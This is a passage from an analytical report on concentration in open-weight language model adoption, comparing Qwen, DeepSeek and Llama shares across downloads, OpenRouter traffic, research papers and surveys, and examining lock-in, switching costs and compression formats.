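If the last figure is right, the effective number of language model families is below four, however evenly the other 49% is spread. The Stochastic Parrot also finds that Meta's monthly downloads fell by 19% in a year, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, while the total grew 2.8-fold. Meta's share therefore fell mainly because other developers' downloads grew, and only partly because its own fell.

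A country's share of downloads can also depend on whether models are credited to their original developers or to the accounts that upload them. Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of recent downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers the same project but gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. In its table, unaffiliated users and international online groups have 21% of downloads, compared with nearly 58% in the paper. These groups upload many copies of other developers' models, so The Decoder's figures probably credit the original developers. For February 2025 to February 2026, Hugging Face's spring survey gave China 41% and the United States 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*.

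### Alibaba's three billion

In August 2026 Alibaba told reporters that its open-weight models had gained more than 3 billion downloads in six months. The day before, Hugging Face had published a count of 2,045 million Qwen downloads since the start of the year, or 2,061 million with every repository included, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. TNW describes Alibaba's figure as about a third larger, but it is nearly 50% larger and covers a slightly shorter period.

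Alibaba may have counted downloads from more sites, since its statement refers to "global downloads" and could include ModelScope. It may also have included downloads of other people's copies. If 38% of all Qwen downloads went to such copies throughout the year, as The Stochastic Parrot found for September, adding them to Hugging Face's figure would give about 3.3 billion for seven months, or 2.8 billion for six. That is close enough to Alibaba's claim to make this explanation plausible, but it is unconfirmed.

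A similar difference in counting rules could explain most of the gap in derivatives. Alibaba's figure is more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448. Including every model with a Qwen tag raised Hugging Face's spring total by more than three quarters. The same percentage increase would bring the summer count to nearly 270,000.

Qwen still ranks first. Even by Hugging Face's lower figure, it had almost five times as many downloads in 2026 as Google, which had 418 million. Meta had 227 million. Qwen's lead in derivatives is much smaller, as Google had 82,506, more than half as many as Qwen.

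Several other totals for Qwen are in circulation, and they are easy to mistake for one another:

| Count | Period | What it covers | Qwen downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to February 2026 | models that generate text | 942 million |
| Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) | 2025 | small Qwen2.5 models, in the year after release | over 750 million |
| Hugging Face | January to July 2026 | nearly all Qwen repositories | 2,045 million |
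| Alibaba | six months to August 2026 | not stated | over 3 billion |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the first. Lambert and Brand found 325.4 million downloads for all Qwen models up to September 2025, yet Praas and colleagues give more than twice as many for a few small models in that year alone. Praas and colleagues took their figures from the public dashboard that accompanies Longpre and colleagues' paper. Unlike the paper, the dashboard does not remove repeated downloads, and it may count other accounts' copies as Alibaba's.

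### How far tags can trace a family

A derived model can be credited to the original model at the root of its chain only if uploaders name the parent of every model in the chain. In the Model Atlas dataset, some entries don't name the base model, and some don't say how the derived model relates to it, such as by fine-tuning or quantisation. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record the origins of the most popular models because the site's data often omitted them.

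A single missing tag can separate many models from their family. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model without tagging Qwen as the base, and 50 other people then make compressed copies of the result and correctly tag it as the base of their copies. All 51 models appear to form a new family, and their downloads aren't counted toward Qwen. Such errors make the population look more diverse than it is. Spam and careless tagging can have the opposite effect by adding models to a famous family that they have little or no connection to.

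Missing tags probably affect some families more than others. Accounts that compress models in bulk often use software that fills in the base model automatically, while a company that adapts a model for its own product may prefer not to advertise where it came from. Family trees are therefore likely to be most complete for repackaged copies, which behave almost exactly like the original, and least complete for heavily modified models.

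According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer survey, most open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned versions, and others were conversions for particular chips. AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original base model of that size. A buyer who chose one of these American releases to avoid depending on Chinese models could still be running parameters that a Chinese company had trained.

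Researchers can sometimes identify a model's undocumented parent by comparing parameters, because a fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to its parent's. This would show that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B derives from a Qwen model, but not that it was trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, because distillation does not copy parameters.

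## What traffic, research papers and company use show

Companies that host models or pass requests to them record how much people use each model, which server scans and download counts don't show. Scientific papers name the models that researchers worked with. A few families also lead in these records, though not always the same ones. DeepSeek's models process most of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, while Qwen leads in scientific papers. Llama, which ranked first on scanned servers, has almost disappeared from OpenRouter.

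### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter records the model, the time and the number of tokens for each request it passes on. *State of AI* analysed these records for more than 100 trillion tokens, without access to the text. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.59 trillion and Meta's 3.96 trillion. DeepSeek had 43% of the total for the ten largest publishers of open-weight models, and the effective number of publishers was 4.2. Grouping models by the family they derive from lowers that number to about 3.8, because TNG, a German consultancy in eighth place, made its popular models by merging DeepSeek's.

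The lead changes faster than annual totals show. In the monthly figures that Lambert and Brand obtained from OpenRouter, Meta had 37.4% of open-weight tokens in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was among the month's ten most used, the only ones in the data. DeepSeek reached 75.6% in June 2025, which implies an effective number below 1.8. By January 2026 its share had fallen to 31.1%, and Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had 27.2% with a model released the month before. The effective number was then between 3.8 and 5.2.

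*State of AI* described this as a decisive shift from near-monopoly to competition among many developers, which fit the data for a few months. In March 2026 DeepSeek's share fell as low as 17%, behind the Chinese company MiniMax, according to 爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a summary of OpenRouter's latest annual report. DeepSeek then released V4 Flash in late April, followed by several updates, and by November it had 65% of open-weight tokens, while Llama had less than 0.1%. With one developer at 65%, the effective number is at most 2.4, however evenly the others divide the rest.

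Open-weight models also took much of the traffic that had gone to closed ones. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the previous year. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. The earlier study had suggested that this share had settled at roughly 30%.

Traffic grew so fast that nearly half of the year's tokens were processed in its last eight full weeks. DeepSeek's share for the whole year, 46% according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), therefore depends heavily on the autumn, and even in the autumn its lead was recent. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for early September listed a preview of Tencent's Hy4 first, with 19.7 trillion tokens, more than the combined total for two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call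 Volume on OpenRouter* reported that by 22 November DeepSeek models had held the top two places for five weeks. In the week to 7 December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone processed 77.8 trillion tokens, while Tencent's newer Hy4 flash lost 65% of its traffic.

Among the most-used models, the country of origin changes less than the developer. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. On 3 August, DeepSeek passed Google in weekly requests, where Google had led for 51 weeks.

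### What a token share measures

Most of these tokens come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys by usage patterns, such as how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. In November 2026, keys with agent-like usage accounted for 79% of all tokens but only 21% of requests. Agents usually resend earlier instructions, files and tool results to the model at every step, so their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's.

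DeepSeek's 65% therefore mainly measures which models agents use, and its share of users could be much smaller. Over the year, DeepSeek had 46% of open-weight tokens but 31% of spending on open-weight models, 凤凰网科技 reports. Tokens may still be a reasonable measure of some risks, because an agent that reads thousands of files and web pages has more chances to encounter a malicious instruction than a person who types six short questions.

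Many companies host the same few sets of weights. 爱范儿 reports that 50 hosting companies offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 through OpenRouter, and that the highest price is 17 times the lowest. SentinelLABS found a similar pattern on exposed servers, where many operators ran models from a few developers. The OpenRouter hosts, however, are identifiable businesses that could withdraw a flawed model. They may also run the same model with different software or compression, in which case some faults would affect only some of them.

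OpenRouter's data don't cover customers who buy directly from a developer, such as companies that use DeepSeek's own service or Alibaba's cloud. The public rankings also leave out requests that users or applications keep private. A large company with its own servers or a long-term contract is less likely to need OpenRouter, so these figures probably overrepresent developers who like to switch models.

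### Requests to hosted models in China

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* offers a partial check from a different group of customers. It uses a sample of requests from the last quarter of 2025 to models on AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosting companies and routes requests to them. It counts requests rather than tokens, so a long agent task doesn't get extra weight for having a lot of text in each step.

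The AI Ping team published relative figures to avoid revealing its traffic volume. It divided each model's number of requests by the number for DeepSeek-V3/R1, the most popular entry, so an entry with half as many requests has the value 0.5. This does not change the entries' shares, so readers can still calculate concentration, but only among the 16 entries in the published chart, not across all of AI Ping's traffic.

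The top entry had 32.0% of these requests, the top two had 57.3% and the top five had 87.4%.

The study's effective number (6.55 by entropy, about 5 by the HHI) makes demand look more diverse than it was, because several of the study's 16 "model families" are versions of the same family. The two largest entries are DeepSeek-V3/R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so DeepSeek had at least 57.3%. The next tier includes three Qwen models (Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B-A22B). If these ranked third to fifth, Qwen had about 30%, and the effective number of families was at most 2.4 by the HHI, less than half the figure for separate versions.

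Which version customers use does matter when a developer has fixed a flaw in a later release. Many AI Ping customers were slow to move to new versions. DeepSeek-V3/R1 still ranked first after DeepSeek had released V3.1 and V3.2, and Qwen2.5-72B remained in use more than a year after Alibaba released it. The study suggests that companies keep a version once they have tested it and adjusted their prompts to it. That is plausible, but figures for a single quarter can't show whether existing customers kept the old version or new customers chose it.

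On OpenRouter, by contrast, 84% of tokens in November 2026 went to models less than three months old. The two results are a year apart, and they may also reflect different kinds of work. A developer can switch a coding agent to a cheaper model in a minute, but a company may have to repeat weeks of tests before changing the model in its customer service program. An old flaw would probably last longer in a system like the customer service program.

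### Models that researchers choose

Scientific papers record model use outside commercial hosting services, including by researchers who run models on university computers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Some names are ambiguous ("Llama" can also mean an animal), so Dunivin trained a classifier to identify which ones referred to models. Many papers also mention a model without using it, so Dunivin trained a second classifier to identify whether the researchers had used the model.

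DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 1,500 passages to train each classifier, after Dunivin had checked its labels against 150 hand-labelled passages. The classifier for use matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. A third classifier removed statements about using AI to write or edit the paper, most of which concerned ChatGPT. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one.

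Dunivin separates papers that used one model family from those that used several. A team that used only Qwen probably preferred it for the job, while a paper comparing ten models gives little evidence of which one the researchers would choose. In the first half of 2026, 7,097 of the 16,125 single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of these 7,097 papers, 3,544 (49.9%) used Qwen, 19.5% used Llama and 6.8% used DeepSeek. The effective number of families was between 3.1 and 3.4, depending on how many families make up the "other" category.

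Papers that used several families were more varied. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of them and Llama in 41.3%, but Qwen made up only about 30% of all uses of open-weight families, and the effective number of families was at least 5. Researchers who compare models include different ones on purpose, so these papers are a poorer guide to everyday choices.

Qwen's lead depends partly on who writes the papers. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that a single-family paper from a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. The size of this gap is uncertain because the author's country was available for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The missing country data doesn't affect the 49.9% figure, which covers all single-family papers.

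Papers also appear months after the research is done, and each counts once, however much the team used a model. Dunivin expects OpenAI's GPT-OSS and recent versions of Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, to become more common as newer work is published.

### Developers and companies

There is less evidence on companies' own systems. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications in May 2026. SlashData, a market research company, ran the survey with Mozilla. Of these developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Every respondent used at least one kind, so the figures don't describe developers in general.

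People who use a model may only be trying it out. Only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. About 40% of all respondents therefore had an open model in a working product, and 45% had a closed one. Among professional developers, the production rate for open models was almost the same in small businesses (53%) as in large ones (57%).

Open-weight models clearly have users beyond hobbyists. But SlashData's published results don't break the answers down by family, so they can't show whether companies prefer Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek. A survey of the exact model used in each product would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

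### Why the leaders differ

The table sets the counts side by side, with an upper limit for the effective number where only the leader's share is known:

| What was counted | Period | Leading family | Effective number (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Ollama servers (SentinelLABS) | mostly 2025 | Llama | unknown, as hosts can have several families |
| Language-model downloads (The Stochastic Parrot) | September 2026 | Qwen, 51% | below 4 |
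| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | about 2 |
| OpenRouter tokens, top ten publishers (*State of AI*) | year to November 2025 | DeepSeek, 43% | 4.2 |
| OpenRouter tokens, top ten models (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31% | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| OpenRouter tokens, all open-weight models (爱范儿) | November 2026 | DeepSeek, 65% | below 2.4 |
| AI Ping requests, versions combined | late 2025 | DeepSeek, at least 57% | about 2.4 or less |
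| Single-family papers (Dunivin) | first half of 2026 | Qwen, 50% | 3.1 to 3.4 |

Wherever an estimate is possible, the population is about as concentrated as one with two to five equally sized families. The results differ more on which family ranks first, with three different families taking that place.

Some of the disagreement comes from how models are labeled. SecurityWeek lists the five most common labels in the server scan as Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2, Qwen3 and Nomic-Bert. Nomic-Bert is an architecture for search models, which strengthens the case that the labels record a model's architecture rather than the model it was derived from. The scan also counts Qwen2 and Qwen3 separately, which may partly explain why Qwen ranks behind Llama.

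The timing of the server scans also matters, because they took place mostly in 2025, when Llama was still near the top in total downloads. Llama's share of all single-family papers was also highest in 2025, at 12.0%, and fell only to 8.6% in the first half of 2026. On OpenRouter, where users can switch models by changing a name in a request, Llama dropped out of the top ten within months of its peak.

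Qwen and DeepSeek differ largely in the size of their models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even with each stored in 4.8 bits it needs about 400 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. Of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, DeepSeek has 47% of those for models with at least 250 billion parameters, and Qwen has 44% of those for models with fewer than 10 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined. Hosting companies need to download a very large model only once, which helps explain how Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model got more than a quarter of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens without a comparable number of downloads.

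Small models are nearly absent from traffic data for the opposite reason. *State of AI* reported that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, objects that such models are designed to run on ordinary computers with programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. OpenRouter doesn't record that use, so a falling share there doesn't mean people are giving up small models.

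Mozilla.ai's objection is sound and fits the download figures, although the company has a commercial interest in making it, because it offers a tool for tracking local use, and it doesn't estimate how much use is missing. Including local use might not change the token ranking much, because a laptop that summarises a few documents a day processes very little text compared with a coding agent. But it could greatly change a ranking by users or running copies, probably in favour of Qwen, Llama and Gemma over DeepSeek.

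Because the groups have different leaders, open-weight use as a whole is probably less concentrated than use within some of the groups. Suppose there are two groups of systems of equal size. DeepSeek has 65% of the first and none of the second, Qwen has 50% of the second and none of the first, and all other families are tiny. The effective number of families is 2.4 in the first group, 4 in the second and about 6 in the two combined. A flaw in DeepSeek's models could then affect about a third of all the systems, but nearly two thirds of the first group. If that group consisted mainly of coding agents, the overall diversity would protect software companies much less than the combined number implies.

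## Why users choose the same few families

In nearly every count of open-weight models, a few families account for most of the use, but the leading family depends on the date and the kind of user. People may choose Qwen or Llama because many others already have, or they may choose independently and agree on which models are best. If people were following each other, the same family should stay in the lead for a long time. That hasn't happened, so popularity alone probably does less to keep users with a family than the concentration suggests.

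### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, described how popularity can feed on itself. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Each user chooses once and keeps that choice. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with simple numbers, in which every earlier user of a technology makes it slightly more valuable to the next one:

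| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who naturally prefer A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier user of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier user of B |
| Users who naturally prefer B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier user of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier user of B |

Suppose model family A has 45 users and B has 20, and each earlier user adds 0.1 to a family's value for the next user. Someone who values B at 10 and A at 8 before counting other users would get 10 + 2 = 12 from B but 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 from A, so they choose A. This happens whenever A leads by more than 20 users, which is the preference gap (2) divided by the gain per earlier user (0.1). From then on everyone picks A and its lead only grows, which economists call lock-in.

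If both kinds of user are equally common, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. Sooner or later one technology gets 21 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, treats the tally as a random walk between two barriers, which makes it possible to calculate the odds. From a level start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and lock-in takes 441 users on average. A lead of 10 raises A's chance to 74%. (These figures assume that a user who values both equally follows their natural preference.)

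Luck matters much less when even a small majority of users prefers one technology. If 55% of arriving users prefer A, it wins from a level start 98.5% of the time. A dominant technology may therefore have been lucky or a little more popular from the beginning, and we can't tell which from its final share. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which presents an early version of the model, Arthur (1983) warned against treating dominance as proof of superiority.

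The winner can even be the worse choice in the long run. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone values A at 10 and B at only 4, but each earlier user adds 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. Every newcomer picks A, although B would have been more valuable after 30 users. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that a supplier who foresees B's potential can win early users by selling below cost. Puffert replies that suppliers often can't foresee it.

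Open-weight models differ from Arthur's technologies in ways that weaken lock-in. People can choose again whenever a new model comes out. The benefit from earlier users may also stop growing, and Arthur noted that two technologies can then share the market. In the first example, nobody would give up a preference worth 2 if earlier users could never add more than 1 to the value of A or B.

### What earlier users add to a model

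A model file's parameters are fixed, so more downloads don't improve it. Early users can help later ones only through what develops around the model: runtime support, compressed copies, tutorials, fine-tuning recipes, research results to compare with, and default choices in model catalogues.

Runtime support has the most obvious effect, since someone who relies on llama.cpp can't use a model it doesn't load. A new model can inherit this support from an older one with much the same design, as Mistral 7B did from Llama. But once the software works, another million users add little to that support, so this benefit levels off early. A developer can also arrange support before release, as OpenAI did for its GPT-OSS models with the makers of Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM.

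Being easy to get doesn't guarantee use, either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that a fair number of companies hosted QwQ-32B, but it got little traffic. DeepSeek's models had both hosts and traffic, and 24 of the 29 companies in the study offered at least one of them.

Compressed copies and fine-tuning tools often come from the same people. According to Hugging Face's summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives, and many of its compressed and ready-to-tune versions are of Qwen models. Unsloth presumably prioritizes models that people already want, so the copies may be as much a result of popularity as a cause. QwQ-32B had hardly any users on the day its page appeared, but it already had compressed copies from three accounts, apparently because of the Qwen team's reputation.

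Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that the same survey described Qwen as part of developers' default workflow for choosing which model to fine-tune and deploy. The survey's evidence is that people kept making about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day for seven months, including between major launches. Habit would produce that pattern, but so would a steady supply of good new Qwen models.

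Tutorials should matter most to beginners. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own machine, found that scattered tools and a steep learning curve put people off open models. A family with plenty of working instructions should appeal more to these people, although the study didn't compare families to test this. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites earlier research that found higher documentation scores for the 1,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models than for the 1,000 least downloaded. Good documentation may bring users, but developers who have the money to write it can often train better models too.

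Researchers also use familiar models so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. The survey of scientific papers in the previous section offers a hint of this. Any family is more likely to appear in a paper that tests several families than in one that relies on a single family, but the difference was much larger for Llama, whose share about doubled, than for Qwen, whose share was only about a quarter higher. Many researchers seem to keep Llama as a point of comparison after choosing another model for their main work.

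Catalogue defaults have probably done more to standardise formats than to concentrate use in a few families. Many Ollama users evidently accept the compressed version its catalogue supplies, since Q4_K_M was so common on exposed hosts. But they still have to type a model's name, so they choose the family themselves. Documentation examples, such as the llama3.2 commands for readers to copy on Ollama's older pages, may influence that choice more, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

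### Quality, licence and size

Some reasons to choose a model don't depend on whether anyone else uses it. Interconnects names quality as the main reason for the success of Chinese open models and treats licences, sizes, documentation and contact with developers as secondary. The dates are consistent with this. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models about seven months later, according to Lambert and Brand's data.

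However, DeepSeek V3 took the lead on Arena, and hardly anyone can run it at home. Much of the growth in downloads came from small Qwen models. Their popularity depends on how good they are for their size, which a comparison of each country's best models doesn't measure.

Licences determine how easily a company can build a product on a model. Most Qwen models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 is stricter. It requires products to display the words "Built with Llama", and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need Meta's permission. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1's similarly permissive MIT licence with helping companies put the model straight into production. That is plausible, but R1 was also new and unusually good at reasoning, so it's hard to say how much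 the licence contributed.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the models with the most downloads and likes mostly have permissive licences, and that the most downloaded models tend to be small, so the effects of licence and size are hard to separate. Some very popular models have restrictive terms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more downloads than any other model of its size, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 89.4 million even though its licence doesn't permit commercial use. Restrictive terms may still deter companies, since researchers and automated tests could account for many of those downloads.

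The range of sizes has a stronger claim to be a cause, because a model that doesn't fit in a computer's memory isn't an option. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Alibaba published 27 of the 70 and Meta 16:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Alibaba's models in the top ten | Meta's models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
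| under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 0 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 7 | 3 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 2 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3 | 5 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 |
| over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 2 |

Alibaba is the only developer with a model in every size class, but it ranks first in only the two smallest. Its overall lead depends heavily on the three classes below 10 billion parameters, which account for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew about as many downloads as six rival developers combined. The comparison slightly favors Alibaba, because several of those rivals barely compete on small machines. 华尔街见闻 reports that the new models from three of them, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, are mostly large, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS model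 has about 20 billion parameters.

Small models also have high download totals because developers release so many of them. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models. When Hugging Face compared typical top-ten models instead of adding up whole size classes, those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. A wide range of models therefore helps a family because more people can run at least one of them and more models add to the family's total.

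### Three tests of lock-in

About a year after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen had passed Llama in total downloads, even though Llama had appeared to have locked in its market the month before the release.

Lambert and Brand call the release of Qwen2.5 a pivotal moment, after which Qwen took a substantial share of new derivatives from both Llama and Mistral. Between July 2024 and March 2025, Google released Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and Mistral released several models, but none set off comparable growth, so releasing new models wasn't enough by itself. In Arthur's example, nobody chooses the rival once the leader is more than 20 users ahead. Qwen gained share despite Llama's lead, so either that lead was worth much less to developers than its size suggested, or Qwen2.5's own advantages outweighed it.

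Llama 4 is the opposite test case, because Meta already had a huge following when it released the model in April 2025. By August, Llama had dropped out of the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter. The 16 Meta models in the size lists all date from 2023 and 2024, so none is a Llama 4 model.

Lambert and Brand describe this as a collapse following the release of Llama 4, but Meta's share of OpenRouter tokens had peaked three months earlier, in the month that DeepSeek released R1. Llama 4 also differed from Llama 3 in size and design as well as quality. Its smallest model had 109 billion parameters, so most home users had nothing to upgrade to. Its new design meant that software support and fine-tuning recipes for Llama 3 didn't simply carry over. The case shows that a famous family name alone can't keep users, but it doesn't show which of these problems drove them away.

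GPT-OSS shows how fast a newcomer can enter. OpenAI had no recent family of open language models before it released the two GPT-OSS models in the second half of 2025. By the end of the year, according to Interconnects, the two were getting about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models, or all of Mistral's. In May 2026 the larger one, GPT-OSS 120B, had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its size class.

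Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare releases like this one with others of similar size and age:

RAM = downloads of the model *t* days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

The score divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its class, at seven ages from 7 to 365 days. The benchmark is the tenth-ranked model rather than the class average because one extremely popular model can raise that average about tenfold. A score above 1 means a model is ahead of the benchmark. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after 180 days, when it had 21.5 million downloads against a benchmark of about 1.06 million.

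Models with similar download counts can have very different RAM scores. After 60 days, GPT-OSS 120B had 6.5 million downloads and Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million, but their scores were 13.68 and 4.09 because small models are measured against a much higher benchmark. Early scores can also mislead. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* rates GLM-5.3's score of 3.39 after seven days as "strong", but MiniMax M2.1 began at 4.16 and had fallen to 0.78 by day 90. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.59 at 90 days, with 648,000 downloads, but its total had reached 16 million by late May 2026.

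Benchmark results can't fully explain adoption. GPT-OSS 120B ranked slightly below MiniMax M2 on a widely used index of model ability. After 90 days, however, it had 10.3 million downloads, while M2's successor, M2.1, had 372,000. GPT-OSS 120B is about half the size of M2.1, which must have helped, but probably not enough to account for a 28-fold difference. OpenAI's fame, the software support it had arranged, and demand from Western companies for alternatives to Chinese models probably all contributed. The first two fit Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, since a well-resourced supplier can provide at launch much of what a newcomer would otherwise need early users to build.

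### Cheap switching and the survival of old models

All three cases are hard to reconcile with strong lock-in, but the market is still concentrated. Easy switching may explain why. Popular runtimes load models from many families, and many hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often change models by editing one name. If most people can move easily and consult the same rankings, they may all move to the same model, then move again when a better one appears. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can therefore produce a large lead in adoption.

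Some users keep their current model even when they know a new one is better, because switching takes work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* notes that services advertising a compatible interface can still return the wrong error codes or reject some settings. Checking that the new model works usually takes more effort than dealing with these differences. Suppose a hobbyist and a company each get a value of 10 from their current model and would get 12 from a new one. If switching takes the hobbyist effort equivalent to 1, the hobbyist changes at once. If the company needs testing equivalent to 5, it stays with its current model because the effort exceeds the gain of 2.

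This could explain why old versions remain in use while attention moves on quickly. Hugging Face's spring survey found that active interest in a model lasts about six weeks after release on average, and that developers who stop improving their models tend to lose share fast. Even Alibaba's record-setting Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gained more than 13,000 of its nearly 19,000 likes in its first month, according to 凤凰网.

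*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes this kind of rise and decline with a formula borrowed from research on citations. The formula gives each model three numbers, for how soon adoption peaks, how quickly interest decays, and how attractive the model is compared with others. The paper used DeepSeek-R1's first 20 days of downloads to forecast a total of 1.3 billion within 75 days. In May 2026, more than a year after release, Lambert and Brand put R1's total at 24.8 million. The forecast was more than 50 times too high, so it is risky to assume that a model's early growth will continue.

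Old Llama models are the main counterevidence. Interconnects wrote in early 2026 that Meta had stopped updating and supporting them, but they were still by far the most downloaded Western models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 152.4 million downloads, and even Llama-2-7b, from 2023, is in the top ten for its size. All-time download totals favour older models, and automated tests inflate the counts. Llama's share of new derivatives is stronger evidence, because people have to decide which model to build on. That share was still about 10% between May 2025 and March 2026, despite few new releases from Meta.

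A 10% share looks much more like what Puffert calls the most trivial form of path dependence than like Arthur's lock-in, in which every newcomer chooses the leader. In Puffert's form, people keep obsolete equipment because they have already paid for it and a replacement would cost more than it is worth. For a company, the equivalent is the prompts, tests and fine-tuned copies it has built around Llama 3.1. The expense of replacing them can keep old weights, and any flaws in them, in service for years without preventing new projects from choosing Qwen.

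Families that have fallen behind can also recover. Two generations of Gemma failed to keep up with Qwen's growth, but Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) called Gemma 4 "a wild success" and predicted that American models would slowly regain ground from early 2027.

### Telling causes from correlations

Memory limits and runtime support affect which models people use, because nobody can run a model without enough memory and working software, but how much they add to any family's share is unknown. The evidence that quality, licences, documentation and compressed copies matter is mostly correlational, and large developers tend to provide all four together. The three cases also show that having the most users isn't enough to keep a family in the lead.

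Before-and-after comparisons could separate some of these causes:

| Possible cause | A useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Runtime support | Downloads before and after a runtime adds support for a model that is already out |
| Quality | Models of the same size, licence and release month with different scores in blind tests |
| Licence | Downloads before and after a developer changes the licence but leaves the weights alone |
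| Compressed copies | Similar models whose first compressed copies appeared on different days |
| Catalogue defaults | Installations before and after Ollama assigns a short name to a different version |
| Switching costs | The same customers' choices before and after a better model comes out |

Most of the necessary data exists, though not all of it is public. Longpre and colleagues have five years of weekly downloads, and for the most popular models they also recorded the design, documentation and access restrictions. Their data could help with the comparisons of licences and documentation, but download counts for each model don't show what a particular user ran before or switched to afterwards.

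Hosting companies are better placed to study switching because they can follow the same customer over time. The AI Ping team suggests tracking groups of customers from the date of each release and measuring how long they keep the old version. If hobbyists moved within days and companies took many months, switching costs would likely explain Llama's survival. If customers with no old system to replace also chose Llama 3.1, they must have another reason, such as its tutorials or its usefulness as a research standard.

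## Why most local copies use the same compressed formats

People who run models on their own machines tend to choose similar compressed formats as well as similar model families. In the server scan, SentinelLABS found models in the GGUF setting Q4_K_M on 48% of hosts. This was the most common setting on university, large-cloud, small-cloud and home networks. Four-bit settings made up 72% of the quantisations observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit weights. Some of the 16-bit copies are probably search models such as Nomic-Bert, which are small enough to run uncompressed. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Models with 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion parameters were almost as common.

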